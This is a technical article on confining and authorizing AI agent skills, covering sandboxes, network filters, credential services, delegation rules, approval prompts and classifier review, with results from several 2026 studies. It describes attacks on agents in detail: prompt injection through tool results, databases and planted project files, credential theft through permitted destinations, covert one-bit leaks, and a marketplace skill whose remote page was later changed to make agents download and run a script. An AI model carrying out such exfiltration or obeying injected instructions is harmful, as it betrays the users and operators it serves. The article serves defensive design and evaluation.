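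Inherited limits would also contain the second Claude Code session that Evans started with permission checks off. The session would show no permission prompts, but it could still reach only the permitted files.

Inherited restrictions don't apply when a script uses a program outside the sandbox to do the work. An already running container service, task scheduler or local tool server starts processes with its own rights. Pirch and colleagues had a similar problem with the monitor they used to record each agent's actions. When attached to a single process, the monitor could miss what that process's children did, and containers started by the agent appeared under Docker's background service instead. They had to make the monitor follow every new process and every Docker command.

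A sandbox must therefore block access to such services unless they enforce the same limits. This makes it harder to support some legitimate skills, such as one that tests software in containers.

### Permitted network destinations

If another job has saved the pull-request descriptions, the release-notes skill needs no network, and the operator can block access completely, which is the easiest rule to enforce. If a skill needs the network, the operator can block every connection from the sandbox except those to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to listed destinations. This stops a script from sending files to an unlisted server or downloading more code from one. The operator has to keep the list up to date, because package installers and web services use many addresses and sometimes change them. The operator also has to restrict name lookups in the same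 way, because a lookup can itself carry data out.

All traffic leaving the sandbox has to go through the same filter. IronClaw has a list of permitted addresses for its tools, but it still fetched an arbitrary web page when Pirch and colleagues asked it to. NemoClaw, which filters traffic for the whole agent, was the only one of the four systems tested that blocked the request.

A permitted destination can still receive stolen data. If the list includes a code-hosting service, a script with an account there can upload the credential file to a project controlled by the script's author, and the proxy records an ordinary connection to an approved address. All four agents failed a related test by sending an unsolicited message to a second person through the messaging service they already used. To prevent this, a filter must check the account, project or recipient as well as the address. If the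 traffic is encrypted, the proxy must decrypt the request to check these details, or the host must make the request on the script's behalf.

Data can also leak without a network connection to an attacker. Help Net Security reports that Meged recovered secrets this way from the automated workflow in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. He described the weakness as a chain: one part of the system approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output by default. Anthropic patched each finding, but Meged kept finding ways around the patches. A network filter can't stop a leak through output that the workflow is supposed to publish, so a more reliable fix is to keep secrets out of any job that publishes its output.

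### Credentials in a separate service

A separate service can hold a credential and perform a few named operations with it. For another skill that has permission to publish release notes, the service might offer an operation called `publish_notes`, which takes a version number and a file. The service checks that the skill may publish for this project, uploads the file with its own credential and returns only success or failure. The script never receives the credential, so it can't copy it or use it after the job.

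The operations have to be narrow. If the service attached the credential to any request a script made, the script could do everything the credential allows, including deleting the project. With `publish_notes`, a hostile script could still publish false notes or put private text in them, but it couldn't delete anything.

Somebody has to write and maintain each operation, and a service that holds many credentials is an attractive target for attackers. The service also has to identify which job is calling, because if it accepts requests from every process on the machine, it becomes another source of ambient authority.

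Credentials can be stored in key files and also in environment variables, which are named values that programs inherit when they start. Pirch and colleagues placed a secret in an environment variable, and OpenClaw printed it on request. The other three agents didn't, and NemoClaw stores no credentials where the agent can read them directly. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a leaked credentials file and a faulty tool allowlist together gave researchers editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

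### Comparing agents with operating systems

The tests described so far are part of a wider comparison by Pirch and colleagues between agents and operating systems. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, because text it reads can manipulate it. The host, which is the software that runs the agent, corresponds to the kernel, tools to the requests programs make to the kernel, skills to programs, and the model's context to memory. A kernel enforces its rules whatever a user does, and they argue that the host should likewise enforce its rules even when an attacker controls the model.

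The researchers chose the most popular GitHub project in each of four categories. OpenClaw is built for broad functionality, IronClaw for security, and Nanobot for minimal code, while NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a secure environment. The researchers ran the agents on Qwen3.5-122B, used the recommended default settings where possible, and turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation advises. They tried each of 16 attacks up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. The table groups the successful attacks by the control they tested and leaves out attacks that didn't apply to an agent.

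| Control | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Limits on injected commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of files, secrets and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Filtering of outgoing messages and requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
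| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw runs an OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox, so comparing the first and last columns comes close to a before-and-after test of sandboxing, although the two used different messaging services. Successful attacks on files, secrets and settings fell from five to one. Attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory all still worked, because the container surrounds the whole agent but doesn't separate the parts inside it. The two sandbox failures came from small mistakes. IronClaw let the agent change its own configuration, and NemoClaw exposed its developers' instructions to the model.

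Two attacks worked on all four agents: sending the unsolicited message, and getting the agent to reveal what another user had told it. All four also put the results of different tools into one model context, so text from one tool can influence how the agent uses the next. Most kept their logs in ordinary files that a skill could overwrite.

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. IronClaw's results hardly changed, but with GPT-5.5 only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without rewording. They attribute such failures to frequent refusals, and they didn't adapt the attacks further because of cost. The request for the file in the home folder failed on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the agent had no sandbox in any of these runs. A platform tested only with a model that often refuses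 could therefore appear to restrict file access when it doesn't.

The study leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code because their environments are more tightly controlled, so these counts don't apply to them. It also tests only direct attacks, and an attack that combines several steps could still succeed against an agent that blocked all 16.

### The capability-confinement theorem

A limit is easier to trust if there is proof that it holds. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) offers such a proof for SkillFortify, a tool that analyzes skills before installation.

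The proof uses eight types of resource: the file system, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. A skill has one of four levels of access to each, ordered as follows, where ⊑ means "is no higher than":

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

Let *D*(*r*) be the level that the skill's author declares for resource *r*, and *I*(*r*) the level that SkillFortify infers from the skill's contents. For example, a web address implies at least READ on the network, and a shell command implies WRITE on the shell. A violation is any resource for which *I*(*r*) is higher than *D*(*r*).

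The theorem has two premises. SkillFortify must find no violations, and its inference must never underestimate the access that an operation needs. It follows that for every operation in the skill that uses resource *r* at level *ℓ*:

*ℓ* ⊑ *I*(*r*) ⊑ *D*(*r*)

Therefore, no operation exceeds the declaration. Bhardwaj proves this first for single operations and then for combinations of them. Running two operations in sequence, choosing between them or repeating one in a loop requires no access beyond what the individual operations need.

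The result covers only operations that SkillFortify can extract from the files. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it doesn't cover commands that a script assembles while running, or harm from how a model interprets a skill's instructions. Those instructions can lead a model to do harm even when the skill contains no malicious code.

The resource types are also too broad to protect the credential file. Reading the project's history and reading the developer's credentials both count as READ on the file system. An update to `collect.py` could add code that steals the credentials without causing a violation.

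A more basic problem is that a skill can declare ADMIN for all eight resources. Since ADMIN is the highest level, *I*(*r*) can never exceed *D*(*r*), and SkillFortify can't find a violation whatever the skill does. The theorem still holds, but it places no limit on the skill's authority. SkillFortify's separate search for known malicious patterns might still flag the skill, but the proof doesn't cover that search.

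The remedy is the same minimum rule that applies to risk ceilings. If *G*(*r*) is the level the operator has granted, the check becomes:

*I*(*r*) ⊑ min(*D*(*r*), *G*(*r*))

SkillFortify has a related check when it selects which versions of skills to install together. It rejects any version that requires capabilities outside an allowed set. If the operator controls that set and excludes ADMIN access from it, the skill that declares every capability fails the check. The check happens only at installation and doesn't restrict a script once it runs.

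Bhardwaj also states a runtime version of the theorem. If a sandbox gives skills no ambient authority, stops them from forging permissions and checks every action against the declaration before it runs, then no action exceeds the declaration. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the sandbox checks every action, so the hard part is building such a sandbox, which Bhardwaj presents as a design for future work. The sandbox would again limit a skill only to what its author declared.

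The evaluation tests SkillFortify as a malware detector, not as a means of confinement. On 540 generated skills, it detected 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. The 20 misses included all eight skills that imitated the name of an organization's private package and four of the eight with names resembling popular skills. Pattern matching alone accounted for all 250 detections, so the results don't show how well the confinement check works on real skills. Bhardwaj warns that the harmless skills were artificial, and that real ones, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

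### Starting isolation before reading untrusted content

A sandbox limits only what starts inside it. If the host loads a project's settings or runs its startup commands before the sandbox starts, the project's author can use the host's full rights. In research announced for the DEF CON conference in August, Novee (2026), the security company where Meged works, found that content from an outsider could make Google's coding agent Gemini CLI run commands on the host machine before the sandbox started.

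Google had fixed the flaw in April. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0 and attributes it to a default in unattended runs, where Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its configuration. The detail about the order in which the sandbox started comes from Novee's account, reported by The Hacker News (2026), and doesn't appear in the advisory. Since version 0.39.1, an unattended run loads a folder's configuration only if the operator has explicitly trusted the folder, as interactive sessions already required. In the mode that approves actions automatically, Gemini CLI had also ignored detailed restrictions in its list of permitted tools, and the update made it apply them.

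Operators still have to review their automated workflows. For those that process strangers' contributions, Google tells operators to follow its guidance on hardening the workflow and then set the same variable that marks a folder as trusted. The variable records the operator's decision but doesn't isolate anything. A platform that runs untrusted projects can avoid relying on that decision by starting each job in this order:

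1. Create the sandbox from rules stored outside the project, with no credentials inside.
2. Copy the project into the sandbox.
3. Start the agent there and let it load the project's settings.
4. Copy out only the expected results, and treat them as untrusted.

In this order, a hostile settings file can still run code, but only within the sandbox's limits. A project also can't use its own settings to request a wider sandbox, so the operator has to handle each exception separately.

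## Tracking which skill is acting and what it passes on

A sandbox applies the same limits to everything inside it, so when an agent loads skills with different limits, the host must also decide which skill's limits apply to each action. Suppose skill A is allowed to contact a documentation site and skill B is allowed to read a credential store. An agent loads both and later tries to send text to the documentation site. Skill A's limits allow this, but the text could contain a password that the agent read while following skill B.

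### Why a tool call doesn't identify the skill behind it

A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, but not the reason for the call. The model produces the call from everything in its context, including the instructions of every loaded skill, the results of earlier calls and the user's request. The host can log which skill the model loaded most recently, but the cause may be a sentence in a skill it loaded an hour earlier. Asking the model for the cause isn't reliable, because text that influenced the call can also influence the answer. *SkillGuard* keeps one permission list for the whole session, so it doesn't need to identify which skill caused a call.

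An earlier skill's output can change both what a later skill does and which skill the model chooses next. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, tested this with real skills from ClawHub. They altered several skills at a time so that each change looked reasonable alone but together they did harm. In one case, three medical skills each made a serious drug warning slightly less prominent, until it disappeared from the summary a doctor would read.

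Attacks in the benchmark's 213 test cases succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, still succeeded 76.5% of the time on average. In cases with three altered skills, undoing one change cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%, so no single skill was responsible for the harm. These rates don't measure how common such attacks are, because the benchmark includes only cases that had already worked in a trial. An attacker needs the user to install at least two altered skills, although a plugin that bundles several could deliver them at once.

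Knowing which skill caused each call wouldn't have stopped most of these attacks. Four runtime defenses missed an average of 88.5% of the attacks, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the altered skills staying within their declared capabilities. Tracking which skill made a call helps when the harm requires a power that one of the skills lacks, as in the example of A and B.

Clearing the conversation between skills doesn't fully separate them, because one skill can influence a saved file that another skill uses in a later session. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) examines such cases.

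### A separate agent for each skill

A host can give each skill its own agent, with its own context and permissions. The host can then trace each call to the skill whose instructions the agent was following. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that Claude Code's subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job, can have preloaded skills and separate tool permissions.

Isolation can make agents much worse at tasks that need several tools. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested IsolateGPT, a research system that puts each tool in its own agent under a central planner. On tasks that needed two tools, it made correct tool calls less than half as often as an unprotected agent and took more than three times as long. The planner also remained vulnerable, and between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded when their instructions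 reached it through a database. The effect on performance may differ when skills are separated instead of tools, but skills that depend on each other's results would face the same difficulty.

Models are poor at choosing permissions for their subagents. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested twelve models in 41 scenarios and measured precision, the share of the file access each model gave its subagents that the work required. No model reached 50%.

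*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) explains that training on completed tasks doesn't directly teach a model to limit a subagent's access, because a subagent with access to every file can finish a job that needs only one. The researchers instead used the written steps in skills to work out what each subtask required, and trained models on the results. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, file-access precision rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, tool precision from 59.9% to 73.3%, and the share of tasks completed from 45.0% to 56.6%. File-access precision of 59.5% still leaves a lot of unnecessary access, so the host should set the maximum access and let the main agent only reduce it.

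### The strictest limit of all loaded skills

If the skills share an agent, the host can allow only the actions that every loaded skill is permitted to take, so it doesn't need to know which skill is acting.

| Rule for A and B together | Read the project | Contact the documentation site | Read the credential store |
| - | - | - | - |
| Pool their powers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take the intersection | Yes | No | No |

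If the two skills pool their permissions, a secret can reach the documentation site. Limiting them to the permissions they share prevents this, because they can then only read the project. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies attackers who look for such pairs, in which each skill passes review alone and the harm requires no permissions beyond those the agent already has.

The rule also prevents A from consulting the documentation and B from using a credential. Each new skill can take powers away from the others, and one that may read only a single file limits the whole agent to reading that file. A hostile author could use this to disable other skills. The restriction must also last as long as a skill's text, or anything it influenced, remains in the context. The rule works best when the host loads only the few skills a job needs. Otherwise, operators will be tempted to raise every skill's limit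 until the agent works again.

### SEAgent and information flow

A host that tracks where information came from can be more selective. For example, it could let A contact the documentation site until the agent reads a credential, then block the connection. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system that makes this kind of decision.

The SEAgent paper defines privilege escalation by comparing what an agent does with what the user's request requires. Let *T* be the smallest set of actions that fulfills the request. Any action outside *T* is an escalation, including a message to another agent or a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments. The definition therefore covers harm done with powers the agent already had, as well as cases where a skill gains new authority. In practice nobody knows *T* in advance, so SEAgent uses rules about information flow as a substitute.

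The model includes five routes to escalation:

- a malicious user's request
- instructions hidden in a tool's result
- instructions planted in a database the agent searches
- a message that gets a more powerful agent to act, which is the confused-deputy problem
- an untrusted agent's own tool calls.

SEAgent records each request as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and arrows show information passing from one to another. In one test, a search agent from an unknown publisher told a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the graph showed a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool.

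Each node also has labels. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents have a trust label, and databases have trust and privacy labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph and labels with its rules. The tests used four rules, all of which block the action:

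| Information comes from | SEAgent blocks |
| - | - |
| An external tool with unverified output | Writing or executing with a tool of moderate or high sensitivity |
| A highly sensitive tool with personal output | Sending email |
| An unverified database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unverified agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

The rules are mandatory in that agents can't waive them, but users can add exceptions. When a rule's action is "ask", a user can choose to always allow the pattern, and SEAgent then adds a permanent exception that it checks before more general rules. A narrow permission can therefore override a broad denial, whereas in Claude Code the denial would take precedence.

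If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. The second rule covers only email, so in the case of A and B, none of the four rules would stop a password from going from the credential store to the documentation site. A platform would have to add a rule for that path or block unknown paths by default.

Ji and colleagues write that wildcards in SEAgent's rules cover indirect routes, but their published algorithm compares each rule only with paths of the same length. If the algorithm is implemented as published, a rule with one wildcard would match only paths with exactly one intermediate step, so it would miss a direct call by an untrusted agent or a chain through two other agents. Anyone adopting the design should test paths of several lengths.

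After each request, SEAgent clears the agents' contexts and the graph but keeps a dictionary of past requests and results with their sources. For the next request, a model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their sources to the graph. But if an agent writes unverified web text to a file and reads it during a later request, the graph may omit the web source and show only a local file tool, which the first rule doesn't cover. SkillRelayGuard, the defense in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, restores information about a file's origin when an agent reads it but lets the agent decide what to do next.

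SEAgent also assumes that tools come from a trusted source. A skill's scripts don't meet that condition, and SEAgent has no label for skills. To use it for skills, a platform would have to run each skill as a labeled agent or add skills to the graph. Either way, the platform would still have to sandbox the skills' scripts.

### How SEAgent performed

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's rules on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of hidden instructions. In InjecAgent, they also planted the instructions in databases. Against an unprotected agent, 7% to 22% of attempts to trigger a harmful tool succeeded, as did 43% to 46% of attempts to steal data and 50% to 80% of the database attacks. In AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded without protection and 0.8% with IsolateGPT. No attack succeeded against SEAgent in either benchmark.

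Those zeros cover only two of the five routes. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for untrusted agents or confused deputies, so they relied on the smart-lock case, which SEAgent blocked. They didn't test malicious users but argue that keeping each user's data separate prevents that attack. The data-theft cases in InjecAgent all send the data by email, the only channel the second rule names, so they provide little evidence about theft through other tools.

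The results also depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people corrected. When Ji and colleagues compared the model's labels for 80 tools with human ones, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model rated a web-browsing tool as low sensitivity when people rated it moderate. Such an error can let an attack through.

To measure false positives, they gave the agents legitimate tasks from API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools. "Correct" is the share of tool calls that matched the expected call and arguments.

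| Tools needed | Correct, no protection | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | Tasks wrongly flagged, IsolateGPT | Tasks wrongly flagged, SEAgent |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent wrongly flagged two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let a planted instruction reach those tools.

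In this test, SEAgent ran with its memory off and took about as long as the unprotected agent. In a separate test with memory on, its average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the average difference modest, but correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. Token use rose by about a third, and the average time for a one-tool task rose from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds.

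In longer conversations between several agents, SEAgent saved tokens by passing on selected memory entries instead of the full history. Token use fell by 32% on travel tasks, where the agents achieved slightly more of their goals, and by 39% on mortgage tasks, where they achieved clearly more. Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. But Ji and colleagues did not label the tools or enforce the rules in these tests because the tools were simulated, so the false-positive rate with several agents remains unknown.

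### What a skill may pass to another

Separate agents still have to call each other, and each call could bring back the pooled powers. The rule for delegation is that the called skill or agent gets at most the intersection of the caller's authority and its own ceiling. If *E*(A) is what A may do at that moment and *C*(B) is everything the host would ever allow B, then B, when A calls it, may do:

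*E*(A) ∩ *C*(B)

In the example, the called skill can only read the project, whichever skill calls the other. If B then calls a third skill, that skill starts with the authority B received, so authority can shrink along a chain but never grow. Bhardwaj proves this for chains of any length. The proof again relies on what skills declare, so a platform should instead use the authority in the host's own records.

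When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's authority must not be broader than the first's in any respect. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares the purpose, kinds of data, operations, destinations and number of further handoffs. In its example, an agent that summarizes confidential contracts is allowed to start a formatting agent that can send text to the user. If the request adds an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses the request before the formatting agent receives any work.

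According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a delegated permission must not outlast the caller's, and the combined spending budgets of agents running in parallel must not exceed what the caller has left. The host also needs definitions that let it determine that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records".

Checks need to continue after the handoff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a new check for every privileged action, and warns that subagents may keep running after someone stops the agent that started them. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs what it delegates, and every verification follows the whole chain back to the original grant and confirms that nobody has withdrawn any part of it. The record should also include the user and the task, because after a few handoffs a credential may identify only the software that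 made the call (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

The intersection limits what a called agent can fetch, but not what its caller tells it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a main agent that looks up data its subagent may not read and pastes the result into the subagent's instructions. To catch this, the host must also inspect or track the message.

The security monitor in *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to specialized reviewers. Operators can add review skills that help a model investigate suspicious actions. Each skill has its own tool list, which the monitor checks against a global list of read-only tools. A review skill can therefore add expertise but not the power to run commands, write files or use the network. This restriction matters because the reviewer reads material that an attacker may have written. A misled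 reviewer can't change the machine itself, but it could still approve a harmful action for the main agent to carry out.

In one benchmark with five agent configurations, ClawSentry reduced the attack success rate from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0%. On clean skills, agents completed 98.7% of tasks. These figures cover the whole monitor, so they don't show how much the read-only list contributed.

### When B needs its own credential

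The intersection rule blocks some legitimate work. Suppose A is writing documentation and needs to know whether version 2.4 is on the company's private package server. B has a login for that server but can't use it when A calls, because A has no access to the credential store.

If B lent the login to A, A could send it to the documentation site, which A is allowed to contact. A could also use the login for anything the server allows until it expires. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that when a called agent needs more authority than its caller has, an independent authority should issue a new grant. Here, the host could grant B permission only to check whether a given version exists. B would run outside A's context, with no route to the documentation site, and return only "yes" or "no". A credential service could do the same job. The host must also check that A is allowed to ask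 the question, or B becomes a confused deputy.

Even this result can leak information. If B could return free text, it could include the login. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but *n* answers with *m* possible values each can carry up to *n* × log₂ *m* bits. A hostile B could ignore the question and reveal a 128-bit key in 128 yes-or-no answers. A hostile A could extract the key in much the same way if it could ask B any question about it. The host should therefore fix the form of the question and the answer, and limit how often A may ask. If the release of version 2.4 is confidential, even a correct answer may reveal it.

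### Cloudflare's single ceiling for a task

A host doesn't need to track individual skills if one ceiling on authority covers everything done for a task. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes such a design for Cloudflare. Before an agent starts, the host finds the permissions shared by an approved template for the task, the person or system that started the task, and the agent service. It then applies the data owner's policies to set the ceiling. The ceiling also applies to other agents working on the task, and the host denies anything the template doesn't list.

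The authority ceiling can fall during the task but never rise. When the agent requests protected data, the host holds back the response and removes the powers that the policy names. It releases the data to the model only after every enforcement point confirms the change. A person can't restore the lost powers by approving a prompt, because broader authority requires a new, isolated task.

Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers. The report is protected, so the host closes the connections to the processor and its support desk before the model receives it. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case, which the host blocks. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as a status and some totals, with a size limit and no free text. The result could leak if the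 format allowed too much or an attacker controlled the approved destination.

This avoids the need to attribute actions to skills, but it doesn't separate skills within a task, and a broad policy will block harmless work. The design is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no attack tests or measurements of its overhead.

It also leaves open what happens when several people share an agent. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, an answer drawn from Alice's data can reveal it to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both may see prevents this but makes the agent less useful, as the intersection did for A and B. Silverlock suggests labeling each item with the permissions under which the agent obtained it, and checking the labels before the item enters the context and again before the agent sends an answer. The host can't rely on the model to preserve the labels in the text it writes.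 Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem.

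## Handling approvals, updates and skills the agent writes

In Cloudflare's design, an agent that needs broader authority must start over in a new task. Most platforms instead let a person widen an agent's authority while it works, by approving an action at a prompt or accepting a new version of a skill. The extra authority can then outlast the job it was meant for, or pass to code that nobody has reviewed.

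### What an approval should record

The operator of the release-notes skill requires consent before the agent overwrites an existing file. When the developer agrees, the host should record exactly what the answer covered. In an invented format, the record might look like this:

```yaml
approval:
  action: replace file
  target: /work/app/RELEASE-NOTES.md
  new-content: <hash of the proposed text>
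  skill: release-notes
  skill-content: <hash of the reviewed files>
  approved-by: developer
  expires: 15 minutes after approval
  uses: 1
```

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. Each entry in the record prevents a particular kind of reuse. Without the target, consent to one file could cover the whole folder, and without the skill's hash, the next version of the skill would inherit the approval. The expiry time limits how long an injected instruction could exploit an approval that the agent never used. The host should record the use before the action starts, because otherwise two copies of the agent could both use the same approval. If the session has loaded several skills, the host can't determine which one caused the call, so it should record the hashes of all of them.

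The host should write the approval prompt itself, from the call it is about to run, because a hostile author could describe publishing a file as "saving a copy". Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", along with the command. If the agent supplies a description like this, the host should label it as the agent's, since text that misled the agent may also have shaped the description.

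No approval can exceed the risk ceiling, so an action above it needs a temporary exception from whoever set the ceiling. If the release-notes skill has to fetch the pull-request descriptions itself, the exception could cover reading them from one address, for this job, during the next hour. The exception then expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to lower the ceiling.

People also need to be able to withdraw an approval mid-job. When a user removes a permission rule in Claude Code, the change applies from the agent's next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, according to Anthropic, the permissions dialog didn't open until the agent had finished its turn, so the agent could keep using a permission the user was trying to remove.

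### One-time, session and saved approvals

Claude Code offers approvals that last for different lengths of time, depending on the action.

| Approval | Example in Claude Code | When it ends | Who else can use it |
| - | - | - | - |
| One-time | "Yes" to a single command | After the action | Nobody |
| Session | Permission to keep editing files | When the session ends | Any skill in that session |
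| Saved | "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command or web domain | When someone removes the rule | Any skill in later sessions in the repository |

Approval to run a program lasts longer than approval to write a file, although running a program is riskier (level 2 rather than level 1 on the scale used earlier). Anthropic limits the risk by making the saved rule name a command, such as `npm test *`. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. For a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules.

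However, the saved rule doesn't name a skill, a version or an expiry date. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its test command. If a later change makes that command upload files, the saved rule still allows it. A platform could keep the convenience of saved rules while tying each one to the hash of the file that defines the command and making it expire after a few weeks.

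The design of an approval prompt can cause users to approve more than they intend. Claude Code lets users attach a comment to their answer. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. Some prompts also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one command and lets a classifier review later actions. Switching to auto mode should require a separate confirmation because it affects more than the command being approved.

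Approving a folder is broader still. Red Hat describes a flaw that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the project and passed their text to the model through a trusted channel. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, five planted files written as ordinary project conventions all caused the model to leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that the user had already trusted the folder. That reasoning is consistent, but it treats one click as approval of every instruction in the folder. A stricter host would record which instruction files the folder contained when the user trusted it, and ask again when one of them changed.

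### Approval fatigue

People who see frequent prompts learn to agree without reading them, and agents act often enough to make this a serious problem. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation at the security company Corelight. In one week, the tool servers used by coding assistants on that workstation contacted the firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times in total. If the host had asked about every connection, the administrator would have faced more than 300 prompts each working day.

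People may pay little attention to permissions. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17% of their participants paid attention to an Android app's permissions when installing it. Only 3% of the people they surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. These percentages don't transfer directly to agents, because Android then showed one list before installation, while an agent's prompt concerns a specific action. Agent prompts are easier to understand, but there are many more of them.

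A platform can check for approval fatigue by occasionally showing users a harmless test prompt they should refuse, such as one with the wrong destination, and counting how many approve it. This is more informative than the overall approval rate, which can be high even when users read carefully, because most of what an agent asks to do is legitimate.

The most effective remedy is for the host to ask for approval less often. It can block actions that should never happen, let the agent work freely inside a sandbox that holds nothing valuable, and ask only about actions with lasting effects outside the sandbox. Saved approvals also reduce prompts, but only by giving the agent standing authority.

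### A classifier in place of a person

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic now promotes this mode fairly actively, and the `/doctor` command, which checks a user's setup, offers to make auto mode the default.

The main argument for a classifier is that it can examine the three-hundredth action of the day as closely as the first. It can also read a long command faster than a person and review actions that users would otherwise have covered with a broad saved approval. Where people approve nearly everything without reading it, even an imperfect classifier could be an improvement.

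The main argument against using a classifier for approvals is that it reads text an attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to mislead it. An attacker with access to the same classifier can also test variations in private until one gets through. Skill scanners already have this weakness, and Trail of Bits bypassed several of them, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the classifier and the agent use similar models, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. A person has a different weakness but may know things that aren't in the classifier's input, for example that the company has no server at the address in the prompt.

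Classifier review works best for routine actions below the approval threshold, and human review works best for actions at or above it. Claude Code supports this division because its ask rules still prompt the user in auto mode. Administrators can also turn auto mode off through managed settings.

A classifier needs the same restrictions as any other approver. It must not be able to permit anything above the ceiling, and if it fails or gives an unclear answer, the host should refuse the action or ask a person. The host must also choose the classifier's model. Evans showed that a skill's header could select a weaker model for the agent, and a skill that could do the same for the classifier could weaken its own review.

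### Why approval lapses when a skill changes

When a person approves a skill, they judge particular files, so the host should tie the approval to the hash of those files. The skill's name and version number are only labels, and its author controls both.

In Claude Code, a name doesn't always identify a single skill. If a personal skill and a project skill are both called `deploy`, typing `/deploy` runs the personal one. A project skill can also replace a skill that ships with Claude Code. A skill's folder may be a link to a directory elsewhere on the disk, so the host has to hash the files in that directory. It should repeat the check each time it loads the skill, because someone may have edited the files since the last session.

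Even small edits, such as spelling corrections, need approval because changing a few words in SKILL.md can send the agent to a different address or remove a safety warning. The host can keep this manageable by showing the reviewer only what changed.

### The AIR test skill

A hash protects only the files it covers. The security company AIR exploited this limit in an experiment that Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published on 22 June 2026. They wrote a skill for building landing pages with Google's design tool Stitch and submitted it to a popular marketplace repository with around 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

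The package contained no harmful code, but it directed the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled for setup instructions. At first the page led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried cleared the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the page to include instructions for the agent to download and run a script. In the experiment, the script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

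The agent's rights on the machine hadn't changed, so by the earlier test this was abuse of ambient authority, not escalation. The review failed because it covered the package but not the page. The skill also told the agent to handle the installation without troubling the user. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that an honest author might give the same instructions for a new tool, so a careful reader could have approved them. The only sign of trouble was an address that didn't belong to Google.

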